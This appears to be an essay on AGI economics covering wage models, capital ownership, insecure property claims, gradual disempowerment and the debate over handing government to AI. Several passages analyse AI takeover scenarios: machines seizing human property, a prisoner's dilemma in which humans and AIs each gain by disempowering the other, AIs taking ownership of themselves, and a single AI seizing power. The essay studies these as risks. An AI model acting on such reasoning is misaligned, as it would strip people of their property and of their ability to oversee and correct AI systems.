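In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) reaches a milder conclusion about wages. He analyses artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do every kind of work without human help, using a finite amount of computing power, or "compute", for each kind. For physical work, he counts the energy that the machines use as part of the compute. He also assumes that the total supply of compute grows without limit.

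The amount of work of kind $i$ that gets done is

$$X_i = L_i + \frac{Q_i}{q_i}$$

where $L_i$ is the number of people doing it, $Q_i$ is the compute assigned to it, and $q_i$ is the compute needed to match one person. AGI makes every $q_i$ finite, but some may be so large that automation isn't worth the money.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck work* must expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. He says it may include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. *Supplementary work* can stay fixed while everything else grows, without becoming extremely expensive. He suggests this includes arts and crafts, hospitality and customer support, and possibly the work of academic economists.

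All bottleneck work is eventually automated. Suppose people kept running the power stations while machines did everything else. As compute grew, the economy would have more and more of everything except energy. The value of extra energy would keep rising until it became worth spending compute on running power stations. The same argument applies to any other bottleneck people tried to keep for themselves.

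This seems to contradict David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which economists often use to argue that people will always have something to sell. A country that is better at making everything still gains by trading with a less productive one, with each making what it is relatively best at. Restrepo replies that the principle doesn't require both countries to specialize completely. Human workers are like a small country trading with a vastly larger one. The small country can't meet the large one's needs in any important good, so the large one makes that good too, and its costs set the price.

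When machines can do all the bottleneck work, people and compute no longer multiply each other's output. They add up. If every kind of work is a bottleneck, total output is

$$Y = v\,(Q + q_1H_1 + q_2H_2 + \dots)$$

Here $v$ is the output that one unit of compute produces, $Q$ is all the compute in the economy, $H_1$ is the number of people with the first skill, and $q_1$ is the compute needed to copy one of them at the task that is hardest to copy. Each person earns $vq$, the value of the compute they save. If copying an accountant with compute costs £50,000 a year, an accountant earns £50,000 a year, however rich the economy becomes.

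People in supplementary jobs that nobody automates earn less than it would cost to have machines do their work. If they earned more, firms would automate the work. A job can therefore survive because it isn't valuable enough to justify the compute, but it won't be well paid.

Since $Q$ keeps growing and the human terms don't, the labour share tends to zero. Restrepo puts the world's computers at about $10^{21}$ calculations per second, based on a 2023 estimate, and one human brain at roughly $10^{15}$ to $10^{18}$. Eight billion brains would therefore still outperform those computers by a factor of thousands to millions. But he cites an estimate that compute could reach $10^{54}$ in the long run, in which case humans would earn less than a trillionth of total income. The comparison is crude, because copying a worker may take much more or much less compute than simulating a brain.

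Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group don't lose. Suppose that 1,000 workers with a typical mix of skills produced £30,000 each before AGI, and that their average wage afterwards was only £20,000. If they moved to a "no-AGI zone" and worked as before, they would produce £30 million, while the rest of the economy would lose only the £20 million their work had been adding. In a competitive economy, someone would take advantage of that £10 million gain, so the average wage can't stay below £30,000. People with particular skills can still lose, because the argument only covers the average.

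Wages during the transition depend on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually, workers move between tasks, and total wages rise. If compute is plentiful but know-how is lacking, automation comes in jumps. Workers whose last unautomated task is in high demand then earn a large premium, which disappears as soon as machines can do the task.

### What the discussants disputed

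Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are much less sure that workers would gain. Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy with no compute, but today's economy is already partly automated, and computers already help raise wages. Wages could therefore be higher under full automation than with no automation and still be lower than they are now. They also point to evidence that when machines take over the most expert part of a job, wages in that job have usually fallen. And if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power, workers might not receive even what they add to output.

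They also question whether any amount of compute can replace a human in every task. Sports spectators, for example, value human struggle and achievement. They acknowledge that this weakens the theory only slightly, since machines need to automate only enough work for output to keep growing.

Their objection to the assumption about growing compute affects the timing more. According to the figures they reproduce, microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year in 1994–2003 but by only 4% a year in 2015–2018. Chips that do many calculations in parallel, such as those used for AI, have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Machines that can do a job may also cost too much to be worth using. The discussants cite a study of visual tasks that computers can already do. It estimated that humans would remain cheaper in many cases for decades, even if the cost of automation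 halved every year.

### Why wages fall in one model and hold up in the other

In both Hanson's and Restrepo's models, machines can replace humans completely, and human labour's share of income then shrinks towards zero. A group of human-only jobs can prevent this in Hanson's model, but in Restrepo's the share tends to zero even if some supplementary work is still done only by people. The models differ on whether the wage itself falls, mostly because of three assumptions.

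One is about *returns to scale*, meaning what happens to output when every input doubles. In Restrepo's model, output doubles too, so a unit of compute is worth the same amount $v$ however many units there are. Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%, and each worker adds less as machines multiply. Hanson chose this figure to avoid growth that accelerates forever, not because he had measured it, and he noted that growth theory often favours constant or increasing returns.

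Trammell works out what happens to wages under full automation in each case. His summary assumes that all workers are alike and so are all machines:

| Returns to scale | Machines and humans still complement each other a little | Machines and humans are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Wages rise or fall | Wages fall |
| Constant | Wages rise | Wages rise or fall |
| Increasing | Wages rise | Wages rise |

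Trammell argues that, with constant returns to scale, wages need not fall even if a robot can do a person's work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. A kilowatt-hour that can do a person's work is itself worth a person's wage, so the owner of the power plant can get rich without the worker getting poorer. This contradicts the common intuition that no one would hire a person at a decent wage if a robot could do the same work so cheaply. In a single industry, adding many robots does lower wages, because the price of what that industry makes falls. Whether this also happens in the whole economy depends on returns to scale.

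The table also shows how much even slight complementarity matters. In one of Trammell's examples, output is $(\sqrt{K}+\sqrt{L})^2$, with both technology terms set to 1. If there is one unit of labour and capital rises from 1 to 100, output rises from 4 to 121 and the wage from 2 to 11. Labour's share of output falls from 50% to 9%, but workers earn 5.5 times as much.

The next difference is the *falling cost of machines*. In Hanson's model, computers get cheaper much faster than factories or vehicles, so machine workers multiply faster than the equipment they use, and every worker has less to work with. Even with constant returns, meaning exponents that add up to one, wages would eventually halve with every fourfold fall in computer prices if the exponent on other capital stayed at 0.5. Trammell describes a similar effect, in which investors move capital from tools for humans into production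 that needs no humans.

Restrepo's model excludes this effect because it assumes that compute can do every kind of work, including making equipment. Cheaper computing then increases compute and output without lowering the wage. The assumption that compute can do all work is strong, since robots still need steel and buildings, which may not get cheaper as fast as chips do.

The forecast also depends on how fast machine prices fall. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but by 8% a year in 2008–2013, according to figures that Thompson and colleagues reproduce. At 8% a year, Hanson's formula gives growth of about 14% instead of 45%, and wages take more than eight years to halve instead of two. Better software can make up for slower hardware progress, though. The discussants also cite an estimate that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and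 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. If machine workers get cheaper at anything like that pace, wages will halve in less than Hanson's two years.

The remaining difference is *scarce land and energy*. Restrepo admits that his no-AGI zone fails if production needs other things in limited supply, because the people in the zone would have to outbid the machine economy for them. For example, if output is the square root of the product of land and workers, 100 units of land and 100 human workers produce 100, split equally between landowners and workers. Adding 9,900 machine workers raises output to 1,000 and rent to 500, but the 100 humans together now earn only 5, down from 50.

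Restrepo argues that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". In the example, their total rises from 100 to 505. But "we" includes people who own no land, and they lose nine-tenths of their income. The argument therefore gives much better reason to think that humans would gain collectively than to think that people who live on wages would.

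Trammell thinks constant returns are a reasonable approximation for now, because natural resources receive a fairly small share of income. He limits this to an economy that isn't too different from today's. Ten years of growth at Hanson's 45% would certainly make it too different, since the economy would be about 90 times larger. Restrepo replies that AGI would also expand the supply of energy and usable land. Neither model shows whether supply would grow faster than the machines' demand, so falling wages remain a serious possibility even if Restrepo is right about everything else.

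### Will people keep paying for people?

Hanson's human-only jobs protect wages as long as their share of spending doesn't shrink too fast. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026, Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, argued that such jobs could be common and not limited to performers such as ballerinas. A doctor's work might be automated except for telling patients their diagnosis, and patients might pay extra for that part. In an experiment he described, people valued a one-off art print much more highly if a human had made it. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, but the price of the AI-made print didn't change.

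The experiment shows that people will pay extra for a human maker, at least for art. It doesn't show what fraction of a much larger income they would spend on human-made things. Imas says that the data needed for a forecast don't exist.

Trammell expects human services to receive a small share of spending. He imagines a Mongolian centuries ago asking what people would buy if machines made everything cheap. The Mongolian might have predicted that people would soon have enough yurts, yogurt and horses and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. This is a good reason to doubt that human services will dominate spending, but wages can rise even if human services remain a small share of it. In Hanson's example, the human-only exponent is just 0.05, and wages still soar. Wages would rise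 unless the share of spending on human services shrank as fast as the economy grew.

### How far substitution had gone by late 2026

By late 2026, machines were writing much of the software at AI companies. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese report on a stock-market filing by the AI company Anthropic, its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic also estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, which covers a much wider range of tasks than coding (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). The Decoder reports that human review of code had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, which fits the phase in which machines make the remaining human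 tasks more valuable. Outsiders can check these claims only in part. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR had unusually close access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Few of these changes had reached the wider labour market. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's own institute, describe the effects on employment and wages so far as relatively muted. They see two explanations: the effects will stay small, or they have only just begun. Instead of choosing between them, they calculate three scenarios for the United States up to 2030, without giving any of them a probability. These are their results for 2030, compared with a path without AI:

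| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Total wages paid | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total income from capital | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, almost all the extra income goes to capital, although machines do only about half of today's cognitive work. The wage in office and professional jobs is 11.5% lower than it would have been, and nearly one in five workers in those jobs is unemployed. In all other jobs, such as construction, the wage is about 34% higher, because AI raises the value of work it can't do. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so it can't be used to estimate how long wages in those jobs would stay higher.

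### Who owns the machines

If most income comes from ownership, forecasting people's incomes requires knowing what they own. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, looks at the United States. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no stocks as of 2022. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently over 0.9 for publicly traded stock. If everyone's wealth earned the same return and wages shrank to nothing, income would become about as unequal as wealth is now.

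Income could become even more unequal, because people own different kinds of capital. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a modest house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. The richest investors can also buy shares in young private companies that ordinary savers can't invest in. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

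Trammell and Patel add that inequality would keep growing if some people persistently saved more than others. In the past, as the rich built more machines, each machine became less useful without extra workers, so returns fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. That limit would disappear once machines no longer needed workers. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been combining underused workers with imported equipment.

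The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that the essay treats several questions as one, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, and how much returns differ between investors. These questions do need separate answers, since a labour share near zero would leave incomes fairly equal if everyone owned similar amounts of capital, as in James Albus's proposal to give every citizen stock in automated industries. The forecast of extreme inequality depends on today's very unequal ownership and on differences in saving and returns that may not last.

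### Two households

In a hypothetical example, two households each receive £30,000 a year when machine workers become competitive. One lives entirely on wages, while the other lives on returns from shares and reinvests enough to keep owning a constant fraction of all capital. The example assumes for now that the law continues to honour the second household's claims.

With Hanson's numbers, the wage falls to about £940 after ten years, 1/32 of its starting level, while the share-owning household receives about £2.7 million. If that household has to reinvest nine-tenths of its income, it can spend £270,000. If people keep some jobs, the wage-earning household receives about £150,000 and the share-owning household about £900,000.

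Restrepo gives no figures for wages, so the ones here are illustrative. If copying the wage earner costs £40,000 a year and compute grows by 30% a year, the wage settles at £40,000, while the income from shares reaches about £410,000 after ten years and keeps rising.

Korinek and colleagues look only as far as 2030. Suppose each household would have had £30,000 that year without AI. In their extreme scenario, a wage earner who keeps an office job has £26,600, one in construction has £40,100, and a household with shares has £54,400. Part of the shareholding household's gain comes from extra investment, because the capital stock is 56% larger than it would have been. A household that kept its old shares and bought no more would gain only from the rise in the rate of return from 6.5% to 8.3%, and would receive about £38,300.

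| Model | Household living on wages | Household owning shares |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, machines can do every job (after ten years) | £940 | £2.7 million |
| Hanson, some jobs stay human (after ten years) | £150,000 | £900,000 |
| Restrepo, with invented values (after ten years) | £40,000 | £410,000 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario (2030) | £26,600 or £40,100 | £54,400 |

The household with shares gains in every row, while the wage household's result ranges from destitution to a fivefold rise. Someone who owns even a small, constant fraction of the machines gains whether Hanson or Restrepo is right. Forecasts of returns on ownership are therefore more robust than forecasts of wages, at least about the direction of change.

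The sample proposal affects these two households very differently. Suppose the gamble succeeds, and wages start at 60% of income and then stay flat, as they eventually do in Restrepo's model. After thirty years, average income is about 17 times today's level and income from ownership about 42 times, but the wage household still has what it has today. In the baseline, with growth of 2% a year and a constant labour share, its income would have risen to 1.8 times today's level. Restrepo's guarantee that workers don't lose compares their wages with those before AGI, so it holds here even though the wage household ends up with little more than half of what it would have had without the machines. For a household that owns nothing and receives no transfers, the proposal is a bad investment even if the risk of extinction is zero.

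## Whether humans would keep their share and their say

The household that lives on shares came out ahead in every forecast, but only because the forecasts assumed its dividends would be paid. A share is a promise that courts enforce. The household that lived on wages would depend on a weaker promise, that voters would keep taxing the owners of machines and passing the money on. Where such promises hold today, the people who benefit from them mostly also do the work, pay the taxes and staff the army. The promises might not hold once machines did the work and the fighting and their owners paid the taxes.

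### What an insecure claim is worth

Suppose that a claim pays $D$ a year, that the payments grow at a yearly rate $g$, and that the owner discounts later payments at a rate $r$. Each year there is also a chance $h$ that the owner loses the claim for good, perhaps because a government seizes it or because the machines that run the company stop paying. A payment due in $t$ years then arrives with probability $e^{-ht}$, and adding up all future payments gives a present value of

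$$\int_0^\infty D\,e^{gt}\,e^{-ht}\,e^{-rt}\,dt=\frac{D}{r+h-g}$$

as long as $r+h$ is greater than $g$.

If $r$ is 6% and $g$ is 2%, a completely safe claim is worth 25 times its yearly income. The multiple falls to 20 if $h$ is 1%, and to 12.5 if $h$ is 4%. For a household that receives £30,000 a year in dividends, a 4% yearly chance of losing them cuts the value of its shares from £750,000 to £375,000. If machines doubled the household's dividends but also exposed it to that 4% chance, its shares would be worth £750,000, the same as before.

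Security matters even more in a fast-growing economy, where most of a claim's value lies far in the future. If a claim's income grows at $g$ = 10% a year and is discounted at $r$ = 12%, a safe claim is worth 50 times its yearly income, and a 4% chance each year of losing the claim removes two-thirds of that value.

The formula gives an average, which can be high even when most owners end up with nothing. In the sample proposal, income from ownership reaches about 42 times today's level after thirty years if the gamble succeeds. With $h$ at 4%, a household has about a 30% chance of still holding its claim by then. Its average income is therefore about 13 times today's, compared with 1.8 times in the baseline, but it has about a 70% chance of having no income. Spreading its savings across many companies wouldn't help if a change of regime wiped out every human claim at once.

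The formula also applies only if $h$ is constant. Suppose that claims have no risk of being lost for twenty years, then a 10% risk each year after that. With the original values of $r$ and $g$, they are worth 17 times their initial yearly income, but anyone who estimated $h$ from the first twenty years would value them at 25 times.

Finally, the formula counts only money. A safe claim is worth 25 times its yearly income whether or not its owner can vote. But people use elections and courts to keep $h$ low, so if they lose political power, they may eventually lose their income too.

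### Why machines might respect property

Hanson expects law to keep the risk low. In his blog post *Prefer law to values*, he compares living among vastly more capable machines to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they look for company they like, low prices and protection from thieves, and don't need to care much about what else the locals want. He argues that if machines settle disputes with people under the same law they use among themselves, people's "retirement income" should buy a comfortable life.

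The LessWrong post *Might law save us from uncaring AI* considers whether machines would obey such a law. It starts by suggesting that, at first glance, anyone with the power to take humans' property would do so if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded the value of anything the humans might produce with it. By this test, once machines outproduce humans at everything, humans' safety depends mainly on the cost of stealing.

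A shared legal system could make it costly for machines to seize human property. Suppose humans own 1% of all wealth and machines own the other 99%. Seizing the humans' 1% might make machines fear for their own property, and so invest less and spend more on guards. If this reduced the value of the machines' 99% by slightly more than 1%, the machines as a group would lose more than they gained.

Sharing a system of property rights with machines would not protect humans if machines could take human property without putting their own at risk. Colonial settlers often enforced contracts among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. Human claims would be safer if people and machines held the same class of shares in the same companies, because a court that cancelled the humans' shares would cast doubt on the machines' shares too.

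Hanson also argues in his Quillette essay that people could do well without owning the machine workers. He considers a mild revolt in which AIs take ownership of themselves and leave most other property alone. Machine workers are easy to copy, so competition would hold their wages near the cost of running them, and owning one would be worth little. For example, if a machine earns £10,500 a year and costs £10,000 to run, its owner loses only £500 a year when it goes free and keeps any land, buildings and other investments.

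In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that modest savings now and secure property rights in the future could ensure that many descendants survive, although richer neighbours might outbid them for scarce things such as sea views. Secure property rights don't help people who have no savings. Farmland and energy are also scarce, and being outbid for them would be much worse than losing a view.

Contracts raise a similar problem. The philosopher David Chalmers's ideal is a proof that AI systems and all their successors will keep certain benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson responds that it would be far easier for older generations to pay younger ones to preserve specific loyalties. One reader objected that property is a social and political convention. If so, a contract protects the older generation only while somebody strong enough to enforce it still wants to.

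Machines also can't yet share people's legal order as Hanson imagines, because they can't own anything or sue anyone. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in the Virginia Law Review that this makes a catastrophic conflict more likely. In their models, humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma: each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does.

Some invented numbers illustrate this. If both sides keep the peace, each gets 3. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Attacking is better against a peaceful opponent (4 instead of 3) and against an attacker (1 instead of 0), so both attack and each gets 1, when peace would have given each 3.

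Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations can. If trade under these rights raised the value of peace from 3 to 6, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. Each side would still do better to attack if it expected the other to, so the rights would make peace possible but not guarantee it. Machines that owned property might also save more than people do, in which case human claims would become safer but make up a smaller share of all wealth.

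All of this works better with many machines than with one, because a machine that ruled alone could steal without alarming other machines. A reader of *Prefer law to values* feared that a single AI would seize power, as armed elites did for thousands of years, and argued that the law must include effective ways to prevent centralized power.

### How people could lose their leverage

People might lose their share even if no machine steals or rebels. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can run without people. In the United States, about 60% of output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output, so companies have to attract workers and please customers. Those customers can pay mainly because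 they do useful work themselves.

States need people to pay taxes, fight and staff the bureaucracy, and they need most people to comply without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this need made governments more inclusive. A state that depended on skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will carry out orders. By contrast, "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue, can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and pay less attention to everyone else.

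Machines could make governments less dependent on their people. Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages, and strikes cut those wages in half. The government loses 30% of its revenue. If machines do most of the work and taxes on wages supply only 4% of revenue, the same strikes cost it 2%. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated force might obey, and better surveillance could stop the crowd from gathering. If machines also draft and interpret the laws, people may no longer understand the laws well enough to contest them.

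Humans could lose their share and their say without anyone planning it. Companies and countries that keep human checks risk falling behind those that drop them. Automation in one area also encourages it in others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and advertising that shift laws and public attitudes in favour of further replacement.

The state could tax the machines and pay everyone a pension, as in Moravec's scenario. Kulveit and colleagues object that people would then depend more on the state just as the state came to depend less on them. A government that provides a household's entire income can threaten to stop paying, and the household has no taxes or labour to withhold in return. Albus's plan to give every citizen stock would make people less dependent on a yearly vote on the pension, but they would still need the state's courts to enforce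 their ownership.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich, and may get richer, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If a household's income doubled while the price of necessities rose fourfold, it could buy only half as many of them, even if it still owned all its shares.

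### Would people resist?

A state that doesn't need people might still look after them. Democracies pay pensions to people who will never work again, and Norway has remained democratic through decades of oil wealth. But these examples are only partly reassuring, because workers vote for pensions expecting to grow old themselves, and Norwegians still do most of Norway's work and pay taxes on their wages. No state has ever been able to do without almost everyone's labour, so there is no direct evidence of how such a state would behave.

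In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only the feedback that speeds the process up. People who fear for their jobs or their freedom can organize against AI, and the trend may then stall or reverse. They may also act long before machines could take over, much as customers who believe a rumour about a bank can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Jedlička borrows from the historian Alex Roland the idea that technology creates options and people decide whether to take them.

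This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline. But Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to get harder as people lose economic power and states automate their security forces. Both views could be right if resistance works early and fails late. People who can still shut down the economy by striking can demand a constitutional right to part of the machines' income. If they wait until nobody needs their work, they may only be able to appeal to fairness. Resistance can also hurt owners, since an uprising against AI companies could destroy a household's dividends as thoroughly as a machine takeover.

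Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, gave a different reply in a Harvard lecture, arguing that people who expect machines to sideline humanity have overestimated how fast it would happen. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that if these people had learned five or ten years ago what AI can do today, they would probably have predicted much more joblessness and disempowerment than has occurred.

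Ball was guessing at what Kulveit and colleagues would have predicted, but slow effects on employment are some evidence that institutions adapt. They are weak evidence about the long run, because Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before full automation. Ball also conceded that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window." Whether such companies succeed would therefore be a better test than today's unemployment rate.

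### Keeping the power to change course

Losing income is different from losing control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals, reliably achieve them, and replace them later. A pensioner who can buy almost anything but has no influence over the law has little control, while a poor voter in a working democracy has some.

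Losing control is more dangerous than losing income. People who lose their income but keep control can vote for new taxes or take over the machines. Without control, they may stay rich for a long time, but they can't restore their income if somebody cuts it off.

In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"* (2019), the economist Patrick Francois considers how humans could keep control in a world where machines are better than people at every task, including invention. He points out that such a society first has to decide who owns the machines. Heavy taxes on inventors can discourage invention today, but once machines do all the inventing, he argues, society can share out their profits without slowing growth, because no human needs an incentive to invent.

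The machines' owners may refuse to share the proceeds. Francois notes that the Soviet elite ruled for decades after losing the cooperation of the masses, without intelligent robots to help. He also worries that countries that protect property well and tax success lightly are likely to develop such machines first and may be the least willing to share.

Taking the owners' shares would count as a loss in the formula for $D$, but it might be the only way to pay the household that has no wages. If investors expected a 4% chance of nationalization each year, then with the values of $r$ and $g$ used above, they would pay only half as much for a machine company and would probably build fewer machines.

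Even with shared ownership, Francois thinks people would still have a lot of political work to do in managing the machines. Suppose that in 2035 people program machines to maximize human welfare, giving no weight to animals for their own sake. By 2050, people may want to protect other mammals as much as themselves, because they have learned more about animal brains or because their values changed as they grew richer. But the machines will still be pursuing the goal set in 2035, after fifteen years of redesigning themselves to achieve it.

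Someone then has to find out what the machines are doing and explain it to the public, and the public has to agree on new goals and put them into effect. Francois expects most human labour to go into these tasks, especially in societies where everyone has a voice. He argues that nobody could settle society's goals once and for all, citing the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions.

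These jobs closely match the sensing, deciding and intervening that Chin and colleagues call a control loop. If any part fails, people lose control. Sensing looks especially vulnerable, since Francois supposes that no human will fully understand the machines. Voters would have to rely on machines to tell them what machines were doing. He also assumes that fail-safes will stop rogue machines, which leaves out one of the main dangers. He shows that a society can't follow its people's changing wishes without asking them, but the people or machines in charge might not want to ask.

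### Handing over government by choice

Some people would give up this political work willingly. In October 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander defended the idea in *Against Against Handover*. Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, summarizes Alexander's distinction between "handoverists" and successionists, who want AI to rule even at humanity's expense. Handoverists still put human interests first, but think that AIs in control might serve those interests best, provided the AIs are *aligned*, meaning that they reliably want what is good for people.

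Alexander finds handoverism plausible and describes several versions, including "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels" and "God". In the "God" version, as Teslo quotes him, people who were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned would ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit.

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that defenders of handing control to AI compare government to driving. They argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, if at all. Similarly, they argue that once AI can cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical.

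The comparison works well for tasks with an agreed measure of success, such as avoiding crashes or detecting tumours. But a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where it goes and can get rid of it, whereas a government helps choose a society's goals. People disagree about which goals are best, and accident statistics can't settle that disagreement.

It also matters whether people can take power back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine government has a 90% chance of making life better by 10 units a year and a 10% chance of making it worse by 50. If the handover is permanent, the average gain is

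$$0.9\times 10-0.1\times 50=4$$

units a year. If people can dismiss a bad machine government after one year, the long-run average is close to 9. With a 20% chance of bad government, a permanent handover loses 2 units a year on average, whereas a reversible one still gains about 8.

A defender of permanent machine rule could reply that people might dismiss a good machine government by mistake, or because a demagogue misled them. That would do harm, but they could reinstate the government later. A better argument for permanence is that if the people can dismiss the machines, so can anyone who seizes power from the people. Protection from tyrants may be one reason for wanting machine rule.

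Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough to be given such power. She also finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or how most of humanity would consent to one. She met resignation as well as enthusiasm among AI workers in San Francisco. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the big laboratories holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside those laboratories. Teslo had lived in the city for only three weeks, so her estimate is a rough impression.

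Ball makes a similar observation about the industry in his Harvard lecture, which he adapted as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). The Harvard Crimson quotes him as saying that the consensus exists "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", whether or not they think it is good. But being inevitable would not make a handover a good investment. If it will happen whatever we do, it belongs in the baseline against which we compare our options, and the only remaining choice is how to make it go as well as possible.

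The dispute became public in late November 2026. Mills reported, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees agreed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had said that society would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI, but that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions.

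Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds this consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) considers it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and points to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

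Delegating tasks is different from giving up authority. A parliament could let AI run air traffic control and still replace the system after a bad year. But delegation can turn into a loss of authority without anyone choosing it. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who formally make every decision but rely on AI to recommend laws, draft them, and explain what existing law says.

Executives at other AI companies had publicly opposed a handover before Marshall's essay on human sovereignty appeared in Time on 1 December. Meta's Alexandr Wang said people should not accept one, and OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

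Mowshowitz thinks such critics lack a workable plan. Every alternative to a handover that he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI at all. A limit on capability is a milder version of a ban, and either would work only if every developer kept to it.

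## Weighing higher incomes against a risk of extinction

Even if humans keep their share of the machines' output and the power to defend it, they still have to decide how large a chance of extinction the extra income would justify. Deciding this requires measuring income and death in the same unit.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) measures both higher incomes and the risk of extinction in years of consumption. He asks how much risk of human extinction people should accept in return for growth of 10% a year, and his answers range from almost none to more than 50%. They depend mostly on his assumptions about how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer and whether the machines also help people live longer.

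### What a year of life is worth

Economists usually infer the value of life from how people treat small risks. Suppose 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,000 a year to do a job that kills one of them a year on average. Together they want $10 million to accept one expected death. US government agencies use values of about that size when they assess safety rules.

A 40-year-old American might live for another 40 years, so $10 million comes to $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year. A year of life is therefore worth roughly six times what a person consumes in it.

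People can value a year of life at more than they spend in it because most of what they buy is worth more to them than it costs. A month's food is cheap, for example, but someone who would otherwise starve would pay almost anything for it.

To use this figure, Jones has to adjust the utility formula. With a curvature γ of 2 and today's consumption set at 1, the usual formula gives $-1/c$, which is always negative. If death counts as zero, everyone would be better off dead. Jones therefore adds a constant, chosen so that a year of life today is worth 6:

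$$u(c)=7-\frac{1}{c}$$

Utility is 6 at today's consumption and cannot exceed 7, however rich people become. When γ is 1, utility is $6+\ln c$, which has no upper limit.

### Running the machines until the risk outweighs the growth

In Jones's first model, people can switch on an advanced AI, run it for $T$ years and then switch it off. While it runs, consumption grows at a rate $g$, and each year brings a probability $\delta$ that everyone dies. To keep things simple, people face the whole risk at the start, and survivors immediately get the final level of consumption and keep it forever. Expected welfare is then proportional to

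$$e^{-\delta T}\,u\!\left(c_0e^{gT}\right)$$

where $c_0$ is today's consumption. Running the AI a little longer makes survivors richer but makes survival less likely. The best time to stop is when the two effects cancel out, which happens when $g\,c\,u'(c)=\delta\,u(c)$. Dividing both sides by $\delta\,c\,u'(c)$ gives

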